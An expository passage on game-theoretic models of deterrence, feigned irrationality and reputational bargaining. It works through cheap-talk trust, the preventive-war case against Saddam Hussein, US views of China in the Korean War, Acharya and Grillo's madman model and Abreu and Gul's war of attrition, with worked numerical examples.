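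The drawback is that trusting countries sometimes meet deceivers. In the example, about 12 percent of encounters end with a false dove arming against a real one. Baliga and Sjöström show that some exploitation of this kind is unavoidable in any arrangement where talking sometimes prevents an arms race. They describe Hitler as a false dove in 1935, when he accepted a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one without intending to respect it. The chance to talk also doesn't guarantee peace, because there is another equilibrium in which both sides ignore everything said.

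Whether talk can build trust also depends on whether the dangerous countries are rational. In the model, these countries choose their words to deceive. If an irrational leader always threatened war and then armed, two countries that both said "hawk" would have less reason to trust each other. Talk fails for a different reason when a surprise attack gains so much that even a normal country would attack a peaceful neighbour. Each side then knows that the other wants to attack, so there is no mistaken fear that talk could remove.

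### The case for disarming Saddam Hussein

Supporters of preventive war apply the first-strike threshold to regimes they think deterrence will not restrain. If such a regime is acquiring nuclear weapons, the harm it could do is growing, so a smaller doubt about its restraint justifies an attack. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, reasoned this way, stating that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" and defending acting first even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

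The chapter argued that the threat of retaliation was less likely to work against leaders of "rogue states" because they were more willing to gamble with their people's lives. Such leaders have unusual preferences but may still be rational. But President George W. Bush also questioned Saddam Hussein's mind, telling Congress in January 2003 that trusting in his "sanity and restraint" was not a strategy, according to the White House's *Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq* (2003). Kenneth Pollack, who supported the war, called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal", which suggests a man who wants to survive but badly misjudges the danger. A larger threat may deter a gambler, and a clearer threat may deter a leader who misjudges danger. Deterrence is impossible only against a leader who follows a fixed rule whatever the threat.

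The political scientists Mearsheimer and Walt (2002), in *Can Saddam Be Contained?*, replied that Saddam's record was that of a cruel but calculating leader. He had started two wars in about thirty years in power. When he attacked Iran in 1980, its new revolutionary government was trying to overthrow him and its army was in disarray. When he invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq was short of money, Kuwait had refused to write off Iraq's debts, and the American ambassador had told him that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute. They argued that nobody had tried to deter him in 1990, so the invasion was not a failure of deterrence.

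They also gave two examples of threats that worked. In the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but did not use chemical or biological weapons, even as the American-led coalition destroyed its army. Two senior Iraqi officials later said they had taken American warnings as a threat of nuclear retaliation. Saddam had earlier used chemical weapons against Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in kind. In 1994 he massed troops on the Kuwaiti border and withdrew them after the United Nations warned him and the United States sent reinforcements.

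This is good evidence against the claim that Saddam ignored threats, but weaker evidence that he would always have understood them. Mearsheimer and Walt concede that the war with Iran cost far more than he expected and that he misjudged the response to his invasion of Kuwait. They answer that many Western experts also expected the Iraqi army to put up a formidable defence. A leader who is slow to recognise danger can still give way once he does, and they add that by February 1991 Saddam was offering to withdraw, though he refused the American demand that his army leave its equipment behind.

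Two successes also do not settle the matter for someone who thinks that a 1 percent doubt justifies war. A supporter of the invasion could agree that Saddam would very probably be deterred and still want to disarm him. But a 1 percent doubt is enough only if striking first is only slightly worse than peace. In Ellsberg's formula, if peace is worth 3 and suffering an attack is worth −97, a preventive war that is 1 point worse than peace is worth fighting at a risk of 1 percent. If the war is 10 points worse, the risk has to be 10 percent. The expected losses from invading and occupying Iraq therefore mattered as much as Saddam's state of mind.

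An attack can also increase the risk it is meant to remove. Mearsheimer and Walt cite a letter to Congress from George Tenet, the head of the CIA, who judged that Saddam was unlikely to use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons against the United States unless it threatened his regime's survival. If Tenet was right, an invasion would have removed Saddam's reason for restraint.

In *Unnecessary Wars*, Söderblom (2004) asks why the United States had helped to arm Saddam if he was mad. Mearsheimer and Walt raise the same point, noting that Washington supported Iraq in the 1980s while Iraq was using poison gas. They infer that American officials rightly expected Saddam not to use it against Americans. But those officials may have cared more about containing Iran. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had feared, so nobody learned whether a nuclear-armed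 Saddam would have been deterred.

### China as an irrational foe in the Korean War

During the Korean War, American officials judged the rationality of Soviet and Chinese leaders very differently. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, uses official records to argue that this difference affected how the United States dealt with each country. Most officials regarded Soviet leaders as hostile but competent and cautious, and kept communicating with them privately. They saw China's leaders as fanatics who could not understand their own interests, especially after China sent troops into Korea in October 1950. Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the intervention "sheer madness", and the diplomat George Kennan described the Chinese as "excited, irresponsible people".

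By then the United States wanted only a ceasefire that would restore the old border, but its officials resisted talks with China for months. They supported a United Nations ceasefire proposal hoping that China would reject it. When negotiations began in July 1951, American officials relied on threats and refused to discuss the reasoning behind China's positions. At one session the two delegations sat in silence for two hours and eleven minutes. The talks stalled for two years over the return of prisoners, and both the Truman and Eisenhower administrations seriously considered using nuclear weapons.

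Yet these officials still thought that threats could influence China, because they usually believed that its leaders understood only force. They thought these leaders would not listen to argument, so they gave up on talks, the least damaging way to reach a settlement that both sides wanted. Many also believed that Chinese commanders were incompetent, which made escalation look less dangerous. Campbell-Seremetis traces this belief partly to racial stereotypes. Unlike in the first-strike game, doubt about China's rationality prolonged the conflict by making talks seem less worthwhile and fighting less harmful, without making anyone certain of an attack.

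The comparison with the Soviet Union is an imperfect test because the Soviet Union was much stronger, and fear of a third world war would have encouraged caution towards it whatever officials thought of its leaders' judgement. Campbell-Seremetis replies that China's relative weakness can't explain the refusal even to talk, since the United States could not easily impose a ceasefire. Domestic politics may partly explain the refusal. Truman's opponents accused him of being soft on communism, and in 1951 about 68 percent of Americans polled opposed negotiating and favoured force.

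*To Deter or Not to Deter* (Graham, 2012) compares the debate about attacking Iran's nuclear programme with the early 1960s, when China was trying to build a nuclear bomb and President Kennedy and many of his officials saw a nuclear-armed China as a serious threat to Western security. The United States did not attack, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, has never used a nuclear weapon in war.

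## How rational leaders come to fight by imitating irrational ones

In the first-strike game, a country that wants peace also wants its rival to know it is rational, because a frightened rival may attack. But in the disputes that Acharya and Grillo model, a frightened rival gives way instead, so a rational leader can gain by seeming irrational.

The analysis begins with a small game between two countries, A and B. A chooses peace or attack. If A attacks, B surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A either agrees to an armistice or escalates to total war. The payoffs depend on w, a number between 1 and 3 that is higher when B does better in a limited war.

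| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 2 | 3 |
| A attacks, B surrenders | 3 | 1 |
| A attacks, B retaliates, A agrees to an armistice | 3 − w | w |
| A attacks, B retaliates, A chooses total war | 0 | 0 |

An attack destroys one of the five units that the two countries share in peacetime. Retaliation destroys another, and total war destroys the remaining three.

If both sides' rationality is common knowledge, A does not attack. A rational A would agree to an armistice, because 3 − w is more than 0. B knows this, so it would retaliate and get w instead of the 1 it gets by surrendering. A therefore expects to get 3 − w from attacking, which is less than the 2 it gets from peace.

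Now suppose B is unsure whether A is rational. With probability p, A is strategic, and with probability 1 − p it is an irrational type that always attacks and always answers retaliation with total war. A has no such doubt about B, and p is common knowledge.

### Why a strategic A attacks some of the time

B would rather surrender to an irrational A than retaliate, since retaliation leads to total war and a payoff of 0. Suppose that after A attacks, B believes A is strategic with probability a. B's expected payoff is then a × w from retaliating and 1 from surrendering. B retaliates if a is above 1/w and surrenders if it is below.

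If a strategic A never attacked, every attacker would be irrational, and B would always surrender. A strategic A could then get 3 by attacking instead of 2 from peace, so it would not stay peaceful.

If a strategic A always attacked, B would learn nothing from an attack, so a would equal p. B would then retaliate every time, as long as its doubt is small enough for p to exceed 1/w. A strategic A would get 3 − w, which is less than it would have got by keeping the peace.

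In equilibrium, then, a strategic A must attack with some probability between 0 and 1. It is willing to do so only if attack and peace are worth the same to it. When B retaliates with probability r, an attack brings A 3(1 − r) + (3 − w)r, which simplifies to 3 − wr. This equals 2 when

r = 1/w.

B must also be undecided, because otherwise it would always retaliate or always surrender. So a has to be exactly 1/w. If a strategic A attacks with probability α, Bayes' rule gives

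a = pα / (pα + 1 − p).

Setting this equal to 1/w and solving for α gives

α = (1 − p) / [p(w − 1)].

This description applies even if leaders don't choose at random, as long as some strategic leaders attack and others don't, in these proportions, and B can't tell in advance which will.

### A one percent doubt and a ten percent risk of war

In Acharya and Grillo's example, B believes there is a 1 percent chance that A is irrational, and w is 1.1. In 10,000 such disputes, A is irrational in 100 and attacks in all of them. A is strategic in the other 9,900 and attacks in 1,000 of them. B can't tell these 1,100 attacks apart and retaliates against 1,000 of them. In about 909 of the resulting wars, A is strategic and agrees to an armistice. In the other 91 or so, A is irrational and the war becomes total.

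A 1 percent chance that A is irrational therefore leads to war in 10 percent of disputes, and over 90 percent of those wars are between strategic types. Imitation also causes the 91 total wars, because if only irrational A's attacked, B would know that its attacker was irrational and surrender, and there would be no war.

In general, irrational A's attack with probability 1 − p and strategic ones with probability pα, and B retaliates against a share 1/w of these attacks. This works out to

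probability of war = (1 − p) / (w − 1).

The expression printed in the paper is slightly larger, giving 10.1 percent in the example, because it leaves out the factor p in pα.

The tenfold increase depends on the payoffs. If w is 2, the risk of war is 1 percent, no larger than the doubt, and half the wars are between strategic types. If w is 2.5, the risk is about 0.7 percent. The increase is large only when w is close to 1, which means B gets little more from a limited war than from surrender. A slight suspicion is then enough to make B give in, and a strategic A can attack quite often before B finds it worthwhile to retaliate. Acharya and Grillo interpret a low w as military weakness, so in their game a weak defender faces a greater risk of war.

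They assume that the doubt is small, but the same reasoning applies to larger doubts. With w at 1.1, the risk of war rises with the doubt until it reaches roughly nine disputes out of ten, at a doubt of about 9 percent. Above that level, B surrenders to every attack even though every A attacks, so there is no war and A gets 3 each time.

At the 1 percent doubt, a strategic A averages 2 whether or not it attacks, so it gains nothing from attacking, while B's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.78. A strategic A would do better if it could commit to attacking 10 percent of the time instead of 10.1. Surrender would then be slightly better for B than retaliation, so B would always surrender, there would be no war, and A would average 2.1. But if B always surrendered, A would gain by attacking more often than it had promised, so B would not believe the promise.

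### When both sides may be irrational

In the full model, B may be irrational too, and the two sides can bargain. If A attacks, B offers A a share of what is left. If A rejects the offer, B chooses between an armistice and total war.

In Acharya and Grillo's numerical example, with their payoffs multiplied by 100, peace is worth 55 to each of two countries, A and B. An attack reduces the total from 110 to 100, and B proposes how to divide the 100. An armistice gives A 54.5 and B 10, and total war leaves both with nothing. An irrational A always attacks and then rejects any offer below 55.5. An irrational B always offers A 45 and starts a total war if A refuses.

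If both sides' rationality were common knowledge, A would expect at most 54.5 from an attack, so it would keep the peace. Strategic countries can stop a war at every stage. A can choose peace or accept B's offer, and B can offer 55.5 or agree to an armistice. Acharya and Grillo chose these rules to make war hard to reach. They count a dispute as a war only if A attacks and then rejects B's offer.

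After an attack, a strategic B considers only three offers:

- a concession of 55.5, which every A accepts
- an ordinary offer of 54.5, which matches A's armistice payoff, so a strategic A accepts it and an irrational A does not
- a greedy offer of 45, which imitates an irrational B.

Any other offer would be a mistake for B. Offering 58 gives A more than even an irrational A demands. Offering 55 concedes more than the ordinary offer and still doesn't satisfy an irrational A. An irrational B offers exactly 45, so offering 50 reveals that B is strategic. A would then refuse and wait for the armistice.

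How the strategic types behave depends on the prior doubt about each country. With the payoffs in the example, there are five cases:

| Doubt about A | Doubt about B | Strategic A | Strategic B, after an attack | Does attacking pay for a strategic A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Above 4.8% | Never attacks | Concedes | No |
| Above 23.3% | Below 4.8% | Always attacks | Concedes | Yes |
| Below 23.3% | 0.83% to 4.8% | Sometimes attacks, accepts any of the three offers | Concedes or makes the greedy offer | Breaks even |
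| 2.8% to 23.3% | Below 0.83% | Always attacks, sometimes rejects the greedy offer | Concedes or makes the greedy offer | Yes |
| Below 2.8% | Below 0.83% | Sometimes attacks, sometimes rejects the greedy offer | Makes any of the three offers | Breaks even |

Strategic types fight each other only when the doubt about B is below 0.83 percent and the doubt about A is below 23.3 percent.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that A is irrational and a 0.8 percent chance that B is. If B makes the ordinary offer instead of conceding, it saves 1 when A is strategic. When A is irrational, B loses 34.5, because it gets 10 from an armistice instead of 44.5 from a settlement. The offer therefore breaks even when strategic attackers outnumber irrational ones by 34.5 to one. Attacks by an irrational A occur in 1 percent of all disputes, so attacks by a strategic A occur in 34.5 percent.

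A strategic A that receives the greedy offer faces a similar problem. It can take 45, or it can refuse and get 54.5 from a strategic B or nothing from an irrational one. Refusing is worthwhile only if A is at least 83 percent sure that B is strategic. A strategic B makes the greedy offer about 4 percent of the time, just often enough to make the two choices equally good for A, and A refuses it about 21 percent of the time. When both are strategic, the refusal leads to a war that either could have avoided.

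Most models of crisis bargaining in which both sides have private information allow several equilibria. This model almost always has only one, because rational leaders in each country have to imitate irrational ones at exactly the rate that makes the other side indifferent between its options.

### The reputation motive and the defence motive

On the one-lane bridge, the reputation motive tempted Ben to flash his headlights, and the defence motive tempted Anna to drive on anyway. Leaders can imitate irrationality only so often, because the imitation loses its value if it becomes too common. If the probability that A is irrational falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the number of irrational attackers halves. Strategic A's must then also attack half as often, in about 17 percent of disputes instead of 34.5 percent, or B would stop conceding.

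The defence motive affects how B responds to an attack. A hesitates to attack partly because B might really be irrational. If A puts the chance of that at 0.4 percent rather than 0.8, A has less to fear, and B compensates by conceding to 72 percent of attacks instead of 94. B also makes the greedy offer half as often, because it cannot pass for irrational as easily, and makes the ordinary offer in 26 percent of cases instead of 2. An irrational A refuses the ordinary offer, so the risk of war rises slightly, from about 0.40 to 0.45 percent, even though A is more certain that B is rational.

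When the doubt about A is between 2.8 and 23.3 percent, B's concessions change in the opposite direction. As the doubt about B falls, B replaces some of its greedy offers with concessions. Every strategic A in this range attacks no matter what B does, so a firmer response would not discourage it.

A has its own defence motive for refusing the greedy offer. The game is nearly over by then, so A no longer needs a reputation, but if it always accepted 45, B would ask for that division much more often.

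The two motives also make an extreme madman less attractive to imitate. If an irrational A demanded 60 instead of 55.5, a strategic A would gain more from each concession, but B would concede to only about 17 percent of attacks. Strategic A's would attack in about 5 percent of disputes instead of 34.5 percent, and they would still only break even.

Military strength has mixed effects for the same reason. If A grew slightly stronger, so that an armistice gave it 54.8 and left B with 9.7, strategic A's would attack in about half of all disputes. B would concede slightly less often, even though its opponent was stronger, to keep A from attacking every time.

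### When it pays to seem irrational

A strategic A doesn't try the madman strategy if the probability that B is irrational is above 4.8 percent. Even if every strategic B conceded, A would sometimes meet an irrational B and have to settle for 45. Above that threshold, this risk outweighs the half point that A gains from a concession.

If both doubts are small, A sometimes attacks but does no better than it would by keeping the peace, because B resists just enough to cancel the gain. Acharya and Grillo point out that this differs from earlier models of reputation, in which a player who can build a reputation gains by doing so.

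Feigning irrationality helps A when others already seriously doubt A's rationality but have little doubt about B's. A's payoff rises in jumps as the doubt about it grows. When the doubt about B is 0.8 percent, a strategic A gets 55 as long as the doubt about itself is below 2.8 percent. Its payoff then jumps to about 55.02, and to about 55.42 once the doubt passes 23.3 percent. A leader whom others consider almost certainly rational would therefore gain nothing by looking slightly less stable, while one whom others already half suspect of being irrational could gain from the same behaviour.

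These gains are small because an irrational A in the example demands only half a point more than peace provides. If it demanded 60 and the doubt about A were 40 percent, a strategic A would gain almost 5 points by attacking. The gain cannot exceed the difference between the irrational A's demand and the payoff from peace.

The defender can benefit much more from doubt about its own rationality. With a 1 percent doubt about A, a strategic B averages about 51.3 if the doubt about B is 0.8 percent. It averages 54.5 if that doubt is between 0.83 and 4.8 percent, and 54.9 if it is higher, because strategic A's then stop attacking. B gets this protection without doing anything irrational, as long as A is unsure whether B is rational.

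### How many wars are between rational sides

With these payoffs, Acharya and Grillo's thresholds imply that strategic types fight each other only if A is more than 99.17 percent sure that B is strategic. If each side is 99 percent sure that the other is strategic, a strategic A accepts even the greedy offer, so every war involves an irrational A. Yet Acharya and Grillo report that about 75 percent of wars in this case are between strategic types.

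Raising A's confidence to 99.2 percent roughly restores the result. The formula then gives 73 percent, but it leaves out wars in which an irrational A refuses the ordinary offer. Including these lowers the figure to about 69 percent. War is also rare in this case, occurring in about 0.4 percent of disputes, so a 1 percent doubt about A doesn't have the tenfold effect it had in the simple game.

Most of the harm from this doubt comes from attacks that end in a settlement, which a count of wars would leave out. Side A attacks in 35.5 percent of disputes, and each attack destroys 10 of the 110 points available in peacetime.

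The 69 percent figure also depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If the doubt about B fell to 0.4 percent, only about 31 percent of wars would be between strategic types. If the doubt stayed at 0.8 percent but an irrational A demanded 60, the share would be about 5 percent, because strategic A's would attack less and B would refuse more demands from irrational A's. The model shows that most wars could be between two rational sides, but it gives little reason to think this is true of real wars.

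### An irrational attacker who can be bought off

Feigning irrationality works only if a truly irrational leader demands something the other side would concede, such as $65 of the $100 in Fearon's example rather than $80. The irrational A in the model makes such a demand. If it didn't, a strategic A would gain nothing by imitating it and wouldn't attack.

The argument also assumes that an irrational A stays satisfied once B surrenders. Acharya and Grillo acknowledge that their model rules out a madman who makes a new demand each time the other side appeases him, and they suggest this as a subject for future work. The simple game gives an idea of what would change. If surrender to an irrational A is worth only 0.5 to B, because he will return, while surrender to a strategic A is still worth 1, B has less reason to surrender. In the example with a 1 percent doubt and w at 1.1, strategic A's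 can then attack in only 5 percent of disputes instead of 10, and the risk of war falls from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent.

*Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk on the limits of the madman theory, raises the same difficulty from the leader's side. A reputation for madness makes his threats more believable but his commitment to peace less credible, especially if the reputation is very strong. An opponent who expects no peace in return has less reason to make concessions. In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian (2024) likewise treat attacks as evolving over time, so a defender has to work out more than how to commit to punishment.

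### One kind of madman

Both sides in the model know exactly how an irrational opponent would behave. If B offers 45, A thinks B may be irrational, but if B offers 46, A knows that B is strategic. In a real crisis, nobody knows so precisely how an irrational leader would behave. A strategic leader might imitate the wrong kind of irrationality, or his opponent might fail to recognise the imitation. The model's rates of attack and concession therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts.

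The model also treats an armistice as a fixed payoff. *Intimidation* (Ghosh, Gratton and Shen, 2019) instead treats the fighting as a contest of reputations. Each side may be a tough type who loses nothing by fighting, so refusing to concede frightens the opponent into conceding. The offers the two sides make before the conflict affect how it unfolds, and also depend on how they expect it to unfold. A leader who imitates a madman in this setting has to consider how long he could keep it up, a question that doesn't arise when a war ends after one decision.

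Another restriction is that only A can attack. Acharya and Grillo interpret A as the country dissatisfied with the status quo. For cases where either country might turn out to be dissatisfied, they propose averaging the results over the two roles. Averaging doesn't cover a crisis in which both can strike at any moment and B might respond to A's apparent madness by attacking first.

### When one side misjudges the other's doubt

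In both games the prior doubts are common knowledge. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) make the same assumption in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, in their basic model of conflict between states that fear each other. They note that the probability of a bad opponent need not be accurate in that model, as long as both sides know what it is.

A mistake about this number can raise the risk of war far more than the doubt itself does. In the simple game with w at 1.1, suppose B's doubt is 1 percent but A thinks everyone knows it is 10 percent. A strategic A then attacks every time, expecting B to surrender. If B knows about A's mistake, it learns nothing from the attack, remains 99 percent sure that A is strategic, and retaliates, so the risk of war rises from 10 percent to certainty.

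The opposite mistake leads to some attacks but no war between them. If B's doubt is 10 percent and A thinks everyone knows it is 1 percent, a strategic A attacks only about 10 percent of the time, and B surrenders to every attack. A leader who overestimates how irrational he looks is therefore in more danger of war than one who underestimates it.

People seem to reason about what the other side believes. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that if A comes to think B is more resolved, A's own resolve may weaken, which may strengthen B's resolve further. They found evidence of such reasoning in a survey experiment. The experiment was about resolve, not irrationality, so it doesn't test this model. But it gives some reason to think that a leader's guess about his own reputation affects whether he stands firm, and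 the model assumes this guess is always right.

### Whether small doubts matter

In the simple game, the risk of war is (1 − p) / (w − 1), so for any given w it falls to zero as the doubt does. In the two-sided example, strategic A's attack 34.5 times as often as irrational ones, so their attacks also disappear when there are no irrational A's to imitate. These results may seem to conflict with Acharya and Grillo's claim that even a small doubt can have a large effect.

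The amount of doubt needed to produce a given risk of war depends on the payoffs. If w is 1.001, a doubt of one in 10,000 still leads to war 10 percent of the time. But at that value B is almost exactly indifferent between surrendering and fighting a limited war, so tiny doubts matter only in very finely balanced disputes. When B has much more to gain by resisting, as at w = 2, a 1 percent doubt leads to war only 1 percent of the time.

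In the simple game, the share of wars fought between two rational sides is always 1/w, however small B's doubt that A is rational becomes. When w is 1.1, wars become rarer as that doubt shrinks, but about 91 percent of them are still between two rational sides.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd reached nearly the opposite conclusion about wars that start from fear. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky report, he found that only a small proportion of conflicts are likely to be between states that both just want security, especially as their information improves. In models like his, a state becomes more aggressive when it thinks its opponent is a bad type, so no normal state wants to look bad. In Acharya and Grillo's model, a state that thinks this may surrender, which gives normal states a reason to imitate bad ones. The number of wars between rational sides therefore depends partly on whether a frightened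 state surrenders or fights.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results suggest that time also matters. They find that when states meet repeatedly and sometimes misread each other's actions, conflict between states that would both prefer peace can remain quite likely even as misreadings become very rare. The disputes in Acharya and Grillo's model, by contrast, end after a few moves. Acharya and Grillo consider the closest model to theirs to be one by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, in which two bargainers can hold out for as long as they like and a slight chance of irrationality leads to wasteful delay.

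## Delay and deadlock when either bargainer may never give way

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extends a result that the game theorist Roger Myerson published in 1991 about a bargainer he called "insistent". Such a bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives it at least that much, and refuses anything less.

Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing $100, and both would rather have money sooner than later. A standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein predicts that they agree at once on about $50 each if their rationality is common knowledge, they are equally patient, and they can make offers in quick succession. Now suppose that Ben is certainly strategic, but there is a 1 percent chance that Anna is an insistent type who demands $60. Myerson proved that a strategic Anna then gets almost $60 with almost no delay, even if Ben is more patient.

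Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, explain why. Ben turns down $40 only if he thinks Anna may back down soon. Each time she doesn't, he becomes more convinced that she never will, so if she keeps holding out, he gives in by some date. Suppose that date were a week away. In the last hour before it, a strategic Anna would refuse anything much below $60, since she could have $60 within the hour. Ben would therefore gain little by waiting, and would do so only if he thought she would very probably back down early in that hour. If she didn't, he would face the same choice with ten minutes left, and again with one minute left. Each time she held out, he would think it much less likely that she was strategic, and soon he would have no reason to wait. He would therefore give in before the last hour began, so the date couldn't be a week away. The same argument rules out any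 date that isn't almost immediate.

### Why neither side can propose an even split

In Abreu and Gul's model, both bargainers may be insistent. Suppose Anna and Ben each demand $60 of the $100. A strategic Ben might like to suggest $50 each, but an insistent Ben would never do that, so the suggestion would prove that he is strategic. Anna might still be insistent, which would put him in the same position as Ben in Myerson's model. He would soon have to settle for $40, so he might as well accept it immediately.

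At every moment, a strategic side therefore has only two real options, which are to repeat its own demand or accept the other side's. Two strategic sides would both prefer an immediate even split to a long dispute, but whichever side proposed it would lose. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds under any rules about who makes offers and when, as long as both sides can make offers often.

The result that the order of offers doesn't matter depends on the irrational types being completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with the example of a type that demands a share but would accept four fifths of it. If Anna were this type and demanded $60, Ben could offer $48, and she would take it. A strategic Anna might reject the $48 and hold out for more, and the order of offers could matter again.

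### The war of attrition

Suppose each side demands a share a of the prize, with a above one half, discounts the future at rate r, and is irrational with probability z. A strategic Ben can have 1 − a now. If he waits for a short time dt, he loses r(1 − a)dt in interest on that share. If Anna gives way in the meantime, he gets a instead of 1 − a, which is a gain of 2a − 1. When she gives way at rate λ, waiting therefore gains him λ(2a − 1)dt on average. The gain and the loss are equal when

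λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1).

In equilibrium Anna gives way at this rate. If she gave way more slowly, Ben would do better to give way at once, and then she would have no reason to give way. If she gave way faster, Ben would never give way, and she would gain nothing by waiting for him. The same reasoning fixes Ben's rate.

Only strategic sides ever give way. The probability that a side has held out until time t is e^(−λt), and this cannot fall below z, the probability that the side is irrational. It reaches z at

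T = −ln(z) / λ,

and by then every strategic side has given way. Until then, the reputation of a side that is still holding out grows as z × e^(λt).

Suppose each side demands 60% of the surplus, has a discount rate of 0.1 per period, and has a 1% chance of being a type that never gives way. Each side then gives way at a rate of 0.2 per period, and any rational bargainer will have given way within about 23 periods.

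| Periods without agreement | Disputes still unsettled | Chance that a side still holding out is irrational |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| 15 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 55% |
| 23 | 0.01% | 100% |

Half of all disputes end within two periods. One in 10,000 never ends, because both sides are irrational.

In equilibrium, a strategic side can do no better than give way at once, so it expects 0.4 of the prize, compared with 0.5 from an immediate even split. Together the two sides lose an average of 2a − 1, or $20 of the $100. That equals the overlap between their demands, which is the amount they are fighting over. In 98 percent of these disputes both sides are strategic.

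This loss depends on the size of the demands, not on the size of the doubt or the sides' patience. If each side had a one in a million chance of being irrational, the longest disputes would last 69 periods instead of 23, but a strategic side would still expect 0.4. If the sides were more patient, with r half as large, each period of delay would cost half as much, but disputes would last twice as long. If irrational types demanded $90, however, each strategic side would expect $10, and the average dispute would last about 40 periods instead of two and a half.

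### Who gives way at the start

If both sides keep holding out, they must become certain of each other's irrationality at the same moment. If Anna became certain about Ben first, a strategic Anna would then give in. But a strategic Ben who expected this would not yield just before that moment. When the sides are identical, the timing matches without any adjustment. When they differ, the side that would take longer to convince the other of its irrationality must give way at the very start with some probability.

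Suppose the doubt about Anna is 2 percent and the doubt about Ben is still 1 percent, with everything else as before. Anna's reputation would reach certainty after about 19.6 periods and Ben's after 23. Ben therefore gives way immediately half the time. If he doesn't, his reputation doubles to 2 percent and the two continue with equal reputations. The extra percentage point of doubt about Anna raises her average payoff when she is strategic by $10, to $50, while a strategic Ben still gets $40.

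Demanding less or being more patient also helps a bargainer. If Anna demands less, Ben loses more by delaying, so she has to give way faster to keep him indifferent. Each period in which she holds out is then stronger evidence that she will never give way, so her reputation grows faster. If Anna is more patient, Ben has to give way more slowly to keep her indifferent, so his reputation grows more slowly.

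### When the delay disappears

Abreu and Gul's best-known result is that delay vanishes as irrationality becomes rare. This holds only under certain conditions, because when the two bargainers are identical, the loss from delay is the same at any level of doubt about the other's rationality.

Offers must be frequent, and the irrational types must make fixed demands. The doubts about the two sides must also shrink at the same rate, so that neither becomes negligible compared with the other. If only the doubt about Ben disappeared, Anna would get the largest share that any of her irrational types demands.

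Then either of two further conditions is enough. The first is that there are irrational types for nearly every possible demand. The second is that no pair of available demands makes the two sides give way at equal rates, so r₁ / (1 − a₁) never equals r₂ / (1 − a₂). Both conditions fail if the two sides are equally patient and each can imitate only one type, which makes the same demand as the other side's type.

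When the two doubts are equal and Anna's reputation grows faster than Ben's, the probability that Ben gives way at the start is

1 − z^(1 − λ₂/λ₁),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are Anna's and Ben's rates of giving way. As z approaches zero, their reputations have further to grow, and even a slight difference in speed eventually decides the outcome. If the rates are equal, however, the exponent is zero and Ben never gives way at the start, however small z is.

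The doubt may have to be extremely small before this limit is a good approximation. Suppose Anna demands $60 and Ben $62, and they are equally patient. If the doubt is 1 percent, Ben gives way immediately only 21 percent of the time. If it is one in a million, he does so half the time, and to reach 90 percent the doubt has to fall to one in a hundred billion billion. If Ben demanded $80 instead, he would give way immediately 90 percent of the time at a doubt of 1 percent. For two evenly matched rivals with similar demands, the identical case is therefore a better guide than the limit at any realistic level of doubt.

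The range of irrational types also limits the damage. When strategic sides can choose which type to imitate, greedy demands lose the race to moderate ones. If nearly every demand is available and there is almost no doubt that both sides are rational, equally patient sides each get about half, and a side twice as patient as its opponent gets about two thirds, as in Rubinstein's model. Abreu and Gul report that Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that identical sides with several possible demands both imitate the mildest one above one half. If that demand is $51 out of $100, the two sides together lose only $2, compared with $20 if it is $60.

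Delay can return even with a full range of demands. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model of Fanning's in which the amount each side loses by waiting may change on a known date, as when an election will alter what two parties lose by blocking a budget. Both sides make aggressive demands and wait, hoping the change will hurt the other side more. Some compromises would benefit both, but proposing one makes waiting more attractive to the opponent, who can still hope for a better deal after the date.

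### What each side imagines the other might be

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how patient two rivals are. Identifying which kinds of irrationality each rival thinks possible is much harder, and the predictions depend on those beliefs.

In the economist Shinsuke Kambe's version, which Fanning and Wolitzky also describe, both sides start out strategic, choose their demands, and may then become stuck with them. They choose demands that add up to exactly the whole prize, so they agree immediately even when the risk of becoming stuck is large. The risk still affects how they divide the prize. If Anna has a 10 percent chance of becoming stuck and Ben has a 1 percent chance, she gets two thirds.

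Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, adds "soft" types, who look exactly like stubborn ones at first but may give in later. In his example, two sides can share 2 units, and the stubborn type never accepts less than 1. If this is the only irrational type, both rational sides get exactly 1. If nine out of ten irrational types are soft instead, with the same total probability of irrationality, almost any division becomes possible in equilibrium, from 0.1 and 1.9 to 1.9 and 0.1.

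The reason is that when a strategic Anna insists on 1, Ben now expects her to give in and keeps waiting. By the time he concludes that she won't, the delay has reduced the value of 1 unit to 0.1, so she would rather accept 0.2 at the start. Wolitzky assumes, mainly for convenience, that strategic sides can prove at the outset that they are rational. The range of outcomes remains wide without this assumption.

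Fanning and Wolitzky report a later result of Wolitzky's on how much a bargainer can secure without knowing what the other side expects. If she has a probability z of being bound by whatever demands she announces, she can guarantee herself a share of 1 / (1 − ln z) against a strategic opponent. This share is about 18 percent when z is 1 percent, and 7 percent when z is one in a million. To get it, she must announce a demand that rises over time to compensate her for any delay. The guarantee is surprisingly large for such small probabilities, but well below the half that each of two equally patient sides gets in Abreu and Gul's limit.

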